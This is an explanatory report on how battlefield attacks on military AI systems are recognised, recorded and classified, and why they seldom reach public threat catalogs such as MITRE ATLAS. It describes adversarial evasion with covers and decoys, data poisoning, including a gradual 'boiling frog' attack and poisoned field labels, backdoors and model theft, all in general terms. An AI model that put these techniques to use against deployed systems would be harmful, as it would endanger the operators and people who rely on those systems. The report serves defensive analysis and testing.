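# Classified military incidents of attacks on AI systems, and how they reach or fail to reach threat catalogs

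## Threat catalogs, classification and the path between them

Military AI systems are weapons, sensors and decision aids that use a trained model for tasks such as finding vehicles in drone video. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make the model err, leak information or fail by altering its inputs, its training data or the model itself. Armed forces at war see these attacks first-hand and record most of what they see in classified reports. Companies, universities and civilian agencies have built public threat catalogs, which list attack techniques, weaknesses or incidents for defenders to consult when they design and test a system. Information from the reports reaches the catalogs only if officials agree to pass it on at several separate points.

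The gap affects testers most directly. Suppose an engineer at the US Department of Defense is planning trials of a model that identifies missile launchers in drone footage. She finds a general entry on fooling image classifiers in a public catalog and builds her trials around its examples. A unit abroad may already have watched a similar model fail against a plywood launcher with a heater inside. If that account is in a file she cannot open, her trials will leave out the heated decoy. The system may well pass, and the person who approves it will not know about a weakness that the opponent who built the decoy already knows about.

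### Kinds of attack, and what each one hits

Evasion means giving a working model an input that it misreads. A crew can hang patterned netting over a truck so that a detector misses it, or set up a dummy launcher that the detector reports as real. Both tricks exploit what the model has learned to detect, without altering the model. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, writing from the US Military Academy for a NATO-linked air power centre, gave further hypothetical examples, in which a classifier mistakes an explosive device for a rock or an enemy jet for a bird. The actual demonstrations he cited were civilian, such as a few pieces of tape that made a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane. He expected worse in war because armies want to send AI into contested areas, where the opponent controls much of the environment and has the time and motive to prepare.

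Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal. For example, an opponent transmits false satellite navigation signals, a drone's receiver computes the wrong position, and the drone reports a target several kilometres from the target's true location. The receiver contains no trained model, and the model that found the target may have worked perfectly.

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data. Someone who breaks into a labelling contractor's files could label pictures of his own side's rocket launchers as lorries, and the next version of the detector would learn to ignore the launchers. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) that poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the attacker uses later.

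Model theft gives the attacker a copy to work on. In the civilian version that Foundjem and colleagues describe, the attacker sends an online model many queries and trains a substitute on the answers. A battlefield opponent will seldom have that access, but he may recover a crashed drone and read the model out of its memory. He can then test disguises against the copy until one works. Even without a copy he has some chance, because an input designed to confuse one model can also confuse another, as Alhajjar explains.

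Evasion, poisoning and theft are attacks on the model, while navigation spoofing is an attack on the sensor that feeds it. Whether spoofing belongs in an AI catalog depends on how broadly the AI system is defined. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2022, defines it broadly. It limits the AI model to the parameters that training produces, but includes physical sensors, preprocessing software and hardware in the AI system, and it counts a flaw in how these parts interact as an AI vulnerability. Under that definition, a report of the misled drone belongs in an AI catalog. An editor who thinks in terms of models would send it to electronic warfare specialists instead. Some attacks fall between the two categories. False radar echoes, for example, can be shaped to make a recognition model report an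 aircraft that is not there, so the signal enters through the sensor but the target is the model. A tester needs to know about all of these attacks and may have to look in two places.

### What the public catalogs hold

The catalog closest to the tester's problem is ATLAS, run by the US nonprofit MITRE. MITRE (2023) describes it as a living knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its faults before an enemy does. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as "Evade AI Model" or "Poison Training Data". Case studies show how techniques fit together in particular attacks. In one, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million. Security analysts use ATLAS to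 assess threats and plan red-team exercises, and developers use it to learn what their systems may face. NATO has had a link to the catalog since March 2023, when MITRE's ATLAS staff started a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI systems.

ATLAS is small but growing fast. The September 2025 edition had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has 101 techniques under 16 tactics. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, lists about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and EC-Council, a training and certification body, counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

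Most of the recent growth in ATLAS that MITRE has described came through work with businesses. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen organisations for their part in a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The sixteen include five banks, Microsoft, Verizon Business and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, but no armed force. The new coverage they highlight concerns language models and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Banks and software companies run these systems, so the emphasis is natural, but it does little to help someone testing a military system such as a launcher detector.

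Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique in ATLAS by the evidence behind it: "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Researchers have published so much on fooling image classifiers that a military case would often fit a technique already on the list. A field report would still add evidence that opponents use the technique, along with details of which disguise they used, against which kind of sensor, and how often it worked.

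*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, is a taxonomy and glossary of attacks and defences, with no running record of incidents. It covers both predictive models, which classify or forecast, and generative models, which produce text or images. Its main classes of attack include evasion, poisoning and privacy breaches. Its stated purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common language, and it is written for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. The tester can use it to name the type of attack the heated decoy represents, but not to learn whether anyone has built one.

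Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the standard list of software flaws. The CVE Program's *About CVE* gives its mission as cataloging publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each, so that security staff can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Software makers, government bodies, security vendors and corporate users all work with the list. It is far larger than the AI catalogs. OpenCVE, a search service, returned 381,947 records in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 new records in November 2026 alone, against 3,009 in November 2025, and its figures for September to November would bring the total to roughly 430,000. Participants in a July 2026 forum on the rising load, held by the CVE Program (2026), described AI tools that find flaws as one cause.

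Very little of this concerns the errors of trained models. The CVE Board oversees the list, and its AI working group has told it that most problems arise in the applications built around models and few in the models themselves. NVIDIA, the chip maker, goes further and argues that a model's susceptibility to adversarial inputs is a statistical property and so does not meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability. If that view prevails, a bug in the software that loads the launcher detector can get a CVE number, but the detector's errors on heated plywood cannot. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of developers' discussions on two platforms for sharing code and models, reports that fewer than 0.1% of 312,868 discussions about security carried a CVE number. Many of those discussions probably did not warrant one, so the figure is better evidence of where developers talk about security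 than of how many flaws go unlisted.

The AI Incident Database, a public database run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects cases of alleged harm or near-harm involving AI systems to help researchers and developers avoid repeating them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. Some are attacks on AI systems, including one that involved hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition, reportedly meant to manipulate a court's AI tool. Two others concern the US military. In one, an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated in a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school. In the other, an unmanned Navy vessel capsized a support boat after receiving an inadvertent command. Neither entry's title describes an enemy interfering with the system.

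That pattern follows from the database's dependence on public media reports, which Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out. Atherton also warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The core fields are a further obstacle. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that they include the date, the organisation operating the system, the system itself and the parties harmed, and a commander would want to withhold nearly all of these.

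The largest collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. Software gathers these from the news and labels them. Many are warnings about what might happen. One entry, labeled a hazard, is an interview in which Elon Musk spoke of human extinction. Among the smallest collections is the AI Vulnerability Database, in which Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports.

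A threat can be missing from any of these catalogs because of secrecy or because the editors have not caught up with public research, and an outsider cannot tell which. Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 distinct threats to machine learning: 55 from published research, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database. They also found publicly documented threats, including ways of stealing commercial language models, that ATLAS did not yet cover.

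### Levels of classification

US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether they expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, and they may do so only on grounds listed in the rules. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and NATO's scale runs from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret. To see a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a judgment by whoever holds the file that she requires it for a particular task, a condition known as need-to-know. The engineer with the launcher detector may therefore hold a Secret clearance and still never learn that the report on the heated decoy exists, so she cannot ask for it. Below the classified levels, the United States has controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide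 policy. Technical data on military equipment often falls into this group, so a test report can be entirely unclassified and still be unfit for a public catalog.

### Incident and weakness

A battlefield event produces information about the incident and about the model's weakness, and different rules apply to each. Suppose that one night in March a detector marks eleven heated plywood launchers as real and a battery fires on them. The incident information includes the date, place, unit, drone, missiles fired, and the source that later revealed the launchers were plywood. The weakness is that the model gives too much weight to heat and outline. A laboratory could have found this weakness without an enemy, and a unit that goes through such an incident may never work out what weakness caused it.

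Classification rules govern what can be released about the incident. Officials ask whether disclosing each detail would harm national security, and someone may eventually be able to write an account that omits the harmful details. The weakness can be classified too, but a separate set of disclosure rules covers whether to tell the people who could fix it or keep it secret for use against an opponent whose own detectors may share it. For software flaws, the US procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh disclosure against secrecy. Because the two sets of rules are separate, officials might release an account of a fooled detector without the cause, or tell the manufacturer the cause while keeping the battle secret.

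It is uncertain how much a tester elsewhere would gain from learning about the weakness. If confusing inputs carry over from one model to another, as Alhajjar says they can, a decoy that beat one army's detector could beat others, and everyone who builds detectors would benefit from knowing about it. Musser and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that weaknesses in AI systems arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, that some last only until the next retraining, and that neither attacks nor fixes necessarily transfer between versions of a model. After two years in review, a report might therefore describe a fault that no longer exists. Finding out whether the decoy works on other models requires testing it on them, and the tester needs access to both the field report and the models.

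### The steps of the path

For the heated decoy to reach the engineer through a public catalog, people in several offices have to act. The usual order is this, though staff sometimes take two steps together and a report can stop at any of them:

1. A soldier or analyst recognises the event as an attack on an AI system and records it.
2. An official decides which parts of the record are classified, and at what level.
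3. Staff place the account in a report, or in a classified annex, a separate secret part of a document whose main text is public.
4. Agencies decide whether to disclose the weakness to those who could fix it or to keep it secret for government use.
5. A foreign disclosure official decides whether allies may see the information.
6. An author writes a version without the sensitive details, obtains permission to publish it, and submits it to a catalog such as ATLAS, which accepts case studies from outside contributors.

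## Recognising and recording an attack on a military AI system

An attack on a military AI system can be harder to notice than radio jamming, which the operator hears as noise. If a net hides a truck from a detector, the drone operator sees a field with no detection box, just as he would if the field were empty. Someone has to find out afterwards that the truck was there and suspect that the net contributed to the miss. That person then needs a reporting system that will accept the observation, and most available systems serve other purposes.

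### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

Detectors make mistakes even when no enemy interferes. Fog, low sun or an unfamiliar type of lorry can each cause a miss, and an operator who has seen a detector do badly on wet days will blame the weather for the next miss in the rain. Even a bizarre error does not prove an attack. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) describes an experiment in which turning a revolver to a new angle made a vision system mistake it for a mousetrap. An enemy could exploit that weakness, but a revolver might also end up at such an angle by accident. Waltzman and Szayna, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, think the difficulty is fundamental to machine learning. Operators may know what a system's makers wanted it to learn, but they cannot be sure what it did learn, so they have no firm standard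 for how it should behave on a given scene.

Timing is a better clue. If misses rise in the week the enemy starts using a new cover, and stay low for vehicles without it, it is reasonable to suspect the cover. Data from a second sensor helps, for instance when a thermal camera still shows a vehicle that the detector has lost in the colour picture. A captured cover helps more, because engineers can put it on their own vehicles and test whether the detector misses them.

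Whether an attack is recognised also depends on which way the model errs. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the plans of a working group from across the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies, sorts attacks in network defence by whether the attacker wants to slip something harmful past the model, swamp it with false alarms until it is useless, or provoke a particular reaction. The same aims make sense on a battlefield, but attacks with different aims leave very different evidence. The crew of a battery that fires at a decoy launcher may later see splintered plywood in the drone video. If the model misses a real launcher, there is nothing to look at unless the launcher fires or somebody finds it by other means. Military files therefore probably contain more about decoys than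 about successful concealment, whichever is more common.

The consequences of an attack can also hide its cause. Waltzman and Szayna open with an invented battle in which an enemy tricks a vision-based targeting system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire, and American tanks shoot at their own side two miles away. They based it on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision. If it happened again with such a system in use, the army would open a friendly fire inquiry. The investigators would examine the radio calls, the maps and the crews' training, but they might not ask whether someone had deceived the targeting system.

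### An invented record and its arithmetic

The following case is invented. A reconnaissance unit flies a drone whose detector marks vehicles in colour video. In early April the enemy begins to drape some of his vehicles with patterned covers, and operators complain that the detector has become unreliable. An analyst goes back through two weeks of recordings frame by frame, checks them against later flights over the same ground, and writes this down:

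| Entry | Invented record |
|---|---|
| System | Reconnaissance drone, colour camera, vehicle detector version 4.2 |
| Period and place | 2 to 15 April, one sector of the front |
| Uncovered vehicles | 108 of 120 found (90%) |
| Vehicles under enemy covers | 66 of 120 found (55%) |
| How the analyst knew a vehicle was there | Frame-by-frame review and later flights |
| Suspected cause | The covers confuse the detector |
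| Missing from the notes | Light, height and distance at each sighting |

The detection rate is 35 percentage points lower for covered vehicles. To see how far chance could account for that, the analyst first works out the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the gap would wobble if the unit could repeat the two weeks many times:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 120 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 120) = √0.0028 ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points

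A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is 35 plus or minus about 10 points, or about 25 to 45. Zero is far outside this range, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

The interval is too narrow because it assumes independent sightings, which in practice they would not be. Vehicles travel and park together, and if the detector misses one truck at the edge of a wood, it will probably miss the next one too. Suppose the vehicles came in groups of six, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within a group. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, and the interval widens to roughly 19 to 51 points. There is still a gap to explain, but its size is much less certain.

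Chance is also only one of the rival explanations. Light is an obvious one, since an army that covers its vehicles may also prefer to move them at dusk. Suppose the missing notes turned up and the sightings divided like this:

| | Full daylight | Dusk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 96 of 100 (96%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Covered | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |

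The totals are the same as before, but the covers now reduce detection by 21 points in daylight and 15 at dusk. Around half of the original gap came from the time of day when the drone happened to see the covered vehicles. Height, distance, vehicle type or a software update in the middle of the fortnight could distort the comparison in the same way.

The analyst's count is another source of error because it includes only the covered vehicles that he or a later flight found. If the covers hid some from everybody, the detector's true rate is probably below the recorded 55%.

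The enemy may have intended the covers for a simpler purpose, such as hiding a truck from human pilots or keeping rain off its load. A trial with captured covers could show whether they hurt the model more than simple concealment does, though not what the enemy intended. Engineers would fly the same drone over the same vehicles when they were bare, under the enemy's cover and under a plain tarpaulin, changing the order through the day so that light affected each condition equally. If the tarpaulin hurt the model's performance as much as the patterned cover did, the cover would be acting as ordinary camouflage, which a tester would still want to know.

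A unit in combat will seldom have the time, spare vehicles or captured covers needed to test whether the covers caused the drop in detection. It can truthfully report only that a large drop was associated with the covers and that the cause is not established. It must then work out where to send the report.

### Cyber incident reports

In the United States, the military's cyber incident system is one place where an attack on an AI system could be recorded. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual CJCSM 6510.01B (2012) describes how it works. Someone who notices an unusual event tells a designated contact, such as a help desk or a security officer. Staff then check the event against set criteria. If it qualifies, they give it a category and enter it in the Joint Incident Management System, a central database that US Cyber Command maintains. If it does not, they can drop it. The manual warns that poor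 analysis during this check will leave some incidents unidentified and therefore unreported.

The manual's examples of events worth noticing, such as a virus alert, a crashed web server, a suspicious e-mail and repeated failed logins, all concern computers and networks. An operator who relied on them would have no particular reason to call the help desk about a truck under a net.

If he did call, the staff would have ten categories to choose from. Two are for intrusions, one at administrator level and one at ordinary user level. Five cover failed attempts to get in, denial of service, breaches of policy by the military's own users, reconnaissance and malicious software. Three are for exercises, events still under investigation and "explained anomalies". None is for a deceived model. Waltzman and Szayna point out that a security breach is usually defined by unauthorised access, but an attacker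 can deceive a model without any access to the system, by changing what is in front of the camera.

The invented record could still fit two of the categories. Category 4, denial of service, applies to activity that "denies, degrades, or disrupts normal functionality" of an information system. On a generous reading, that includes a cover that takes a detector from 90% to 55%. Category 9, explained anomaly, is for suspicious events that turn out not to be malicious, including malfunctions and false alarms. A clerk who thinks of the detector as unreliable software would choose Category 9.

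The choice of category affects how quickly the incident must be reported and who must be told. A high-impact Category 4 incident requires a warning to the next level within 15 minutes, a report within four hours and a database entry within six. Category 9 requires no initial warning, and the deadlines are 24 hours for the report and 72 for the entry. More importantly, the armed services must tell the managers of centrally run programs about Category 4 incidents that affect their programs, but have no such duty for Category 9. Whether the office that buys and updates the detector learns about the covers could therefore depend on how a clerk reads the word "degrades".

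Category 8, for events still under investigation, would suit the unit's uncertainty at first, but nobody may close a case in that category. Staff must eventually move it to a category for attacks, attempts or rule-breaking, or declare it non-malicious. The analyst found that the covers probably caused the drop and that dusk may partly explain it, which fits neither outcome well.

The report form raises similar problems. Its technical fields suit a network intrusion: the internet addresses and ports of the source and target, the operating system and its version, what the intruder used the machine for, and how the intrusion was detected. For a patterned cover, most of the answers would be "not applicable". A careful author could give a full account of the covers in the fields for a narrative description, the root cause and the "technique, tool, or exploit used", but might not think to include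 the detector's version, the light and the counts. An analyst who later searched the database for deceived models would also have to guess which words the author had chosen. The manual lets the services and commands add items to the form for their own purposes, so any of them could add a line on model errors without waiting for a new manual.

Staff also leave gaps when they report more familiar events. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reports that defence contractors must file after cyber incidents. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the auditors estimated that 55% of these reports gave the outcome as unknown, so a reader could not tell whether the attack had succeeded. About 20% did not state clearly, or at all, whether the incident involved a military program, platform or system. Contractors had three days to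 report, but an estimated 51% of the reports on incidents from 2015 to 2021 took more than four. These reports came from companies with security departments and described attacks that leave logs. A reconnaissance unit reporting on a detector would have less help and less evidence, so its reports would probably be no more complete.

The Pentagon has since tightened the rules. Its chief information officer issued a new instruction on cyber incident response in August 2023, and GAO then closed its recommendation that the department assign someone to oversee incident reporting. Clearer oversight should make reports more complete for events that people already recognise as cyber incidents, but it will help less with events that nobody thinks to report.

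### The other reporting lines

US forces report jamming through a procedure called Joint Spectrum Interference Resolution, which is governed by a Joint Chiefs manual in the 3320.02 series. A unit gives the frequency and equipment affected, the place and times, and the character of the interference. This works well when a drone loses its satellite signal, but not when a painted or patterned cover misleads a recognition model, because the cover has no frequency to report. False radar echoes shaped to mislead the model would qualify for a report because they are signals, but the reports go to spectrum specialists, whose job is to find the transmitter and deal with it. They could consider the case resolved without asking how the model classified the echoes.

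Captured equipment goes to technical intelligence, a specialty with its own US Army manual, ATP 2-22.4. If soldiers bring back one of the covers, specialists can establish what it is made of, how it reflects light and heat, and perhaps who made it. This is valuable evidence that the front-line unit lacks, but it doesn't show how the detector is vulnerable. For that, somebody has to test the cover against the detector, and the intelligence team may not have the detector or even know that it exists.

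Testers on a range know where every vehicle stands, so they can measure a miss directly instead of reconstructing it from video. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A test report is the natural place to record that a model was deceived, with figures to support it, but testers can only try the deceptions they know about.

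After an operation or exercise, units can enter observations in the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, under the Joint Chiefs' 3150.25 series of directives. An entry is largely free text, with an observation, a discussion and a recommendation, so an officer could describe a fooled detector there. Of the existing reporting lines, this may be the one where the invented record would fit most easily. But entries tend to offer advice for other units, such as "check covered shapes by eye", which is sensible but contains almost none of what an engineer would need to reproduce the failure.

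Some observations may never be reported because the people involved simply fix the model. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described the need for such fixes at a September 2024 event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she complained of models that developers update perhaps twice a year, while the enemy starts covering things in tarps or switches to other vehicles. She wanted users in the field to label new pictures and retrain the model themselves, without an engineer beside them. Her command had received about 100 proposals for such tools and chosen five to test with five groups of users the following month.

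This is the right priority for the command. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week. A model that waits six months for a correction will be wrong for most of the time it is in use. The effect on a catalog is mixed. Newly labelled pictures of covered vehicles are an excellent record of an attack, in some ways better than a written report, because another team could run its own detector on them. But the user files them as training data. Unless somebody adds a note that the enemy introduced these covers in April and that detection fell to 55%, the pictures will be used to train the next version of the model with no record that they show an attack.

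A repository only for AI incidents could record the model's version, the misleading input and the proof that the model was wrong. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or the British Ministry of Defence has a working one. Such a repository would still depend on a soldier or analyst recognising that the event belonged there, so a short addition to the forms that units already fill in might achieve more. It would help even to ask units whether an automated detection or recommendation turned out to be wrong, and how they know.

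### Jammed shells and bombs in Ukraine

The best public figures on the defeat of guided weapons in Ukraine concern Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Russian forces interfered with the satellite signals, so no AI model was involved. The case is still useful because its evidence, like the invented record, is a success rate that falls after the enemy changes something, and because it shows how such evidence reaches the public.

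According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, which drew on confidential Ukrainian assessments, more than half of the Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the share fell below 10% over the following months. The Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reports that nearly 3,000 shells were fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

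The Ukrainian analysts blamed jamming, which was probably the main cause. They also warned that the exact success rate is uncertain, because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers did not see where many of them landed. If the unobserved shells did better or worse than the others, the 6% is wrong by an amount that nobody can now calculate. The same warning would apply to the detector's record. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that steer by means other than GPS. It is unclear why, but something besides satellite jamming may have affected at least those shells.

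The evidence on JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary aircraft bombs into guided ones, is easier to interpret because both sides kept changing the conditions. Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023. Within weeks their success rate fell, and they missed by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. Ukraine reported the problem, and in May the United States and the manufacturers delivered a version that resisted jamming better. Russian forces then increased their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its low in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year. A decline that follows each new countermeasure is stronger evidence of enemy action than a single long decline. The engineers in the invented trial would take the cover off and put it back on for the same reason.

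All this became public through an apparently deliberate leak. Ukraine's military command had written the reports between autumn 2023 and April 2024 and shared them with the United States and other supporters, hoping to get the weapons fixed. Officials then agreed to answer the Post's questions because they wanted attention for what the army needed. The public evidence is thin. According to the New York Times account carried by The Japan Times (2024), people familiar with the research showed reporters one of two confidential reports and only described the other. They spoke anonymously because the documents contained classified military information. Outsiders cannot check the counts behind the published percentages.

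American officials said much less. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, acknowledged in April 2024 that an adapted weapon had failed in Ukraine for several reasons, including jamming. He did not name the weapon, but outside experts worked out that he meant the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, an aircraft bomb modified for launch from the ground. A catalog editor who had only his remark would not have enough information to make an entry.

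### Tyres on Russian bombers

The tyre case comes much closer to an attack on an AI model, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In late summer 2023, commercial satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with objects spread over their wings, and sharper images showed that these were tyres. An early article on the defence news site The War Zone, *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, suggested that the tyres might break up an aircraft's heat signature and so confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. It added that nobody knew how well this worked. Others thought the tyres were meant to give some physical protection against drones.

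About a year later, at the CSIS event, Moore called tyres the "classic unclassified example". She said many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane if you put tyres on top of its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as American confirmation of Russia's purpose.

Moore's remark supports a weaker claim than that. She did not name Russia, although she almost certainly meant it, and she was describing how models behave, not why Russia had acted. She gave no detection rates with and without tyres, and no example of a missile that missed. She was also speaking for the command that covers the Middle East, which had not been tracking those bombers. Russia may not have been thinking of AI, either. The War Zone pointed to missiles with infrared imaging seekers, such as Storm Shadow and a land-attack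 version of Ukraine's Neptune, and a seeker can match an image against a stored reference without a trained model. The public evidence shows that tyres can confuse some computer vision models, and that Russia put tyres on its aircraft, probably to confuse some kind of image-matching weapon. It does not show whether the tyres ever defeated a particular AI system in the field.

Moore called the tyres the classic unclassified example, so she very likely knows of classified ones. She could discuss the tyres because they were already visible in commercial satellite pictures, which would not have been true of a cover that only a military drone had photographed.

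The jamming that ruined Excalibur's accuracy does not affect imaging seekers, because they do not rely on radio signals. As armies move to such seekers, or to drones that find targets with a trained model, their opponents have more reason to use tyres, paint and covers. Russia had already painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, most likely to draw weapons away from the real ones. If this trend continues, attacks will shift from jamming, which has its own reporting procedure, to visual deception, which has none.

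### Poisoned data

Poisoned training data would be harder to uncover by the routes that exposed the shells and the tyres, neither of which involved poisoning. It would not show up in satellite images, and it would not cause a sudden run of misses for a commander to complain about. Shipp and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" attack on models that learn what normal activity looks like and keep training on live data. The attacker makes his activity slightly more unusual each time, but never enough to set off an alert. Eventually the model accepts as normal what it would once have flagged, without ever appearing to fail.

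The field retraining that Moore wants could create a similar opening, though this is speculation. An enemy who noticed that the drones had learned to spot his covers could put the same covers over rocks and wrecks. Hurried users might label some of those as vehicles, and retraining on those labels would make the detector worse. An investigator could establish this only if the unit had kept the old pictures, the labels and a record of who added them and when. Shipp and colleagues call it critical to consider where data and labels come from and who has handled them. The technical fields on the cyber incident form cover details such as addresses, ports and operating systems, and would not prompt anyone to save that history.

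## Deciding what in the record is classified

The analyst who compared covered and uncovered vehicles cannot make his result secret on his own authority. Only designated senior officials may classify something for the first time, and everyone below them applies decisions those officials have already made. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) gives them this power. The order still stands, although the Biden administration began a process to reform the system, as Federal News Network reported, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *2025 annual report* describes further work on structural reform. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the government, names the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, published in August 2026.

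### Classifying something for the first time

An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which the president, the vice president and agency heads hold and can delegate in writing. The US government must own, produce or control the information. The information must concern at least one of eight listed subjects. Finally, the official must reasonably expect that disclosing it would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

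The subject test excludes little in a case like the patterned covers. The list includes "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The fooling of a detector on a military drone fits at least two categories. The damage test is harder to pass, because the official has to explain what an enemy would do with the fact. If he has significant doubt about the need to classify the information, he must leave it unclassified, and he must choose the lower level if he has significant doubt about which one applies.

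He should also name a specific date or event that ends the classification. If he cannot, the default is ten years, which he can extend to 25. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), the manual that governs this work at the Pentagon, requires an event that others can verify. For the detector, a sensible choice would be the day the last US unit stops using version 4.2, with a fixed date as a backstop. Ten years would be too long for a model that developers may replace within six months.

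Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. A drop from 90% to 55% would embarrass the company that built the detector and the office that bought it, but that is not a lawful reason to classify the figure. The figure may also help the enemy, and an official who can describe that harm has a lawful reason to classify it. A reader who sees only the marking cannot tell whether embarrassment played a part.

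### Guides and copied markings

Original decisions are a tiny share of all classification decisions. ISOO counted 53,425 original decisions across the government in fiscal year 2015, up 14% on the year before, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). In the same year, people made tens of millions of derivative decisions, in which they copied or applied an existing marking. Anyone who summarises a Secret report, or marks a new document by following written guidance, is classifying derivatively and needs no special authority, but must carry the old markings forward. If the sources have different declassification dates, the latest date applies to the new document.

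The written guidance comes mostly from security classification guides. A guide is a set of tables for one system, plan or mission, with a row for each kind of information. Under the Pentagon manual, each row gives the classification level, the reason and the date of declassification. Three short statements beneath each classified row explain why the information is valuable, what damage its disclosure would do, and how a writer can refer to the subject without using anything classified. The third statement could be very useful to someone preparing a catalog entry, though for some items it is only "N/A". The manual forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" because users have to interpret vague rows for themselves and may classify information too high or too low.

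Outsiders cannot look up how any guide treats a fooled detector. The manual bars the public release of guides, even unclassified ones, because a list of the facts worth protecting is itself informative. Under the manual, guide writers should consider protecting effectiveness, failure rates, test results and countermeasures such as decoys. They should also ask how knowledge of a weak spot would help someone plan a countermeasure, and whether secrecy can protect the weak spot or it is inherent in the system. A table of recurring themes in intelligence reporting adds that reports "revealing the effectiveness of decoys, deception, disinformation" and similar capabilities merit protection. An official who followed this advice would very probably classify the covers' effect.

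The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, and the manual leaves the classification of such information to the government that supplied it. An American official would usually need Ukraine's agreement to release a Ukrainian count of missed vehicles, even if the official thought it harmless.

### Guides that cover AI

Congress told the Pentagon in 2018 to develop classification guidance for its AI activities. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was responsible for the guidance, still had no guide in March 2020, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). The auditors thought a guide was essential for keeping opponents from devising effective countermeasures to AI systems. The lead electronics engineer on an Army AI project told them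 that the lack of one was his biggest governance problem. He found it difficult to judge when publicly available information he used to develop AI became Defense Department data that needed extra protection. The department's reply did not make clear what it would do about the guide, so the auditors left their recommendation on it unresolved.

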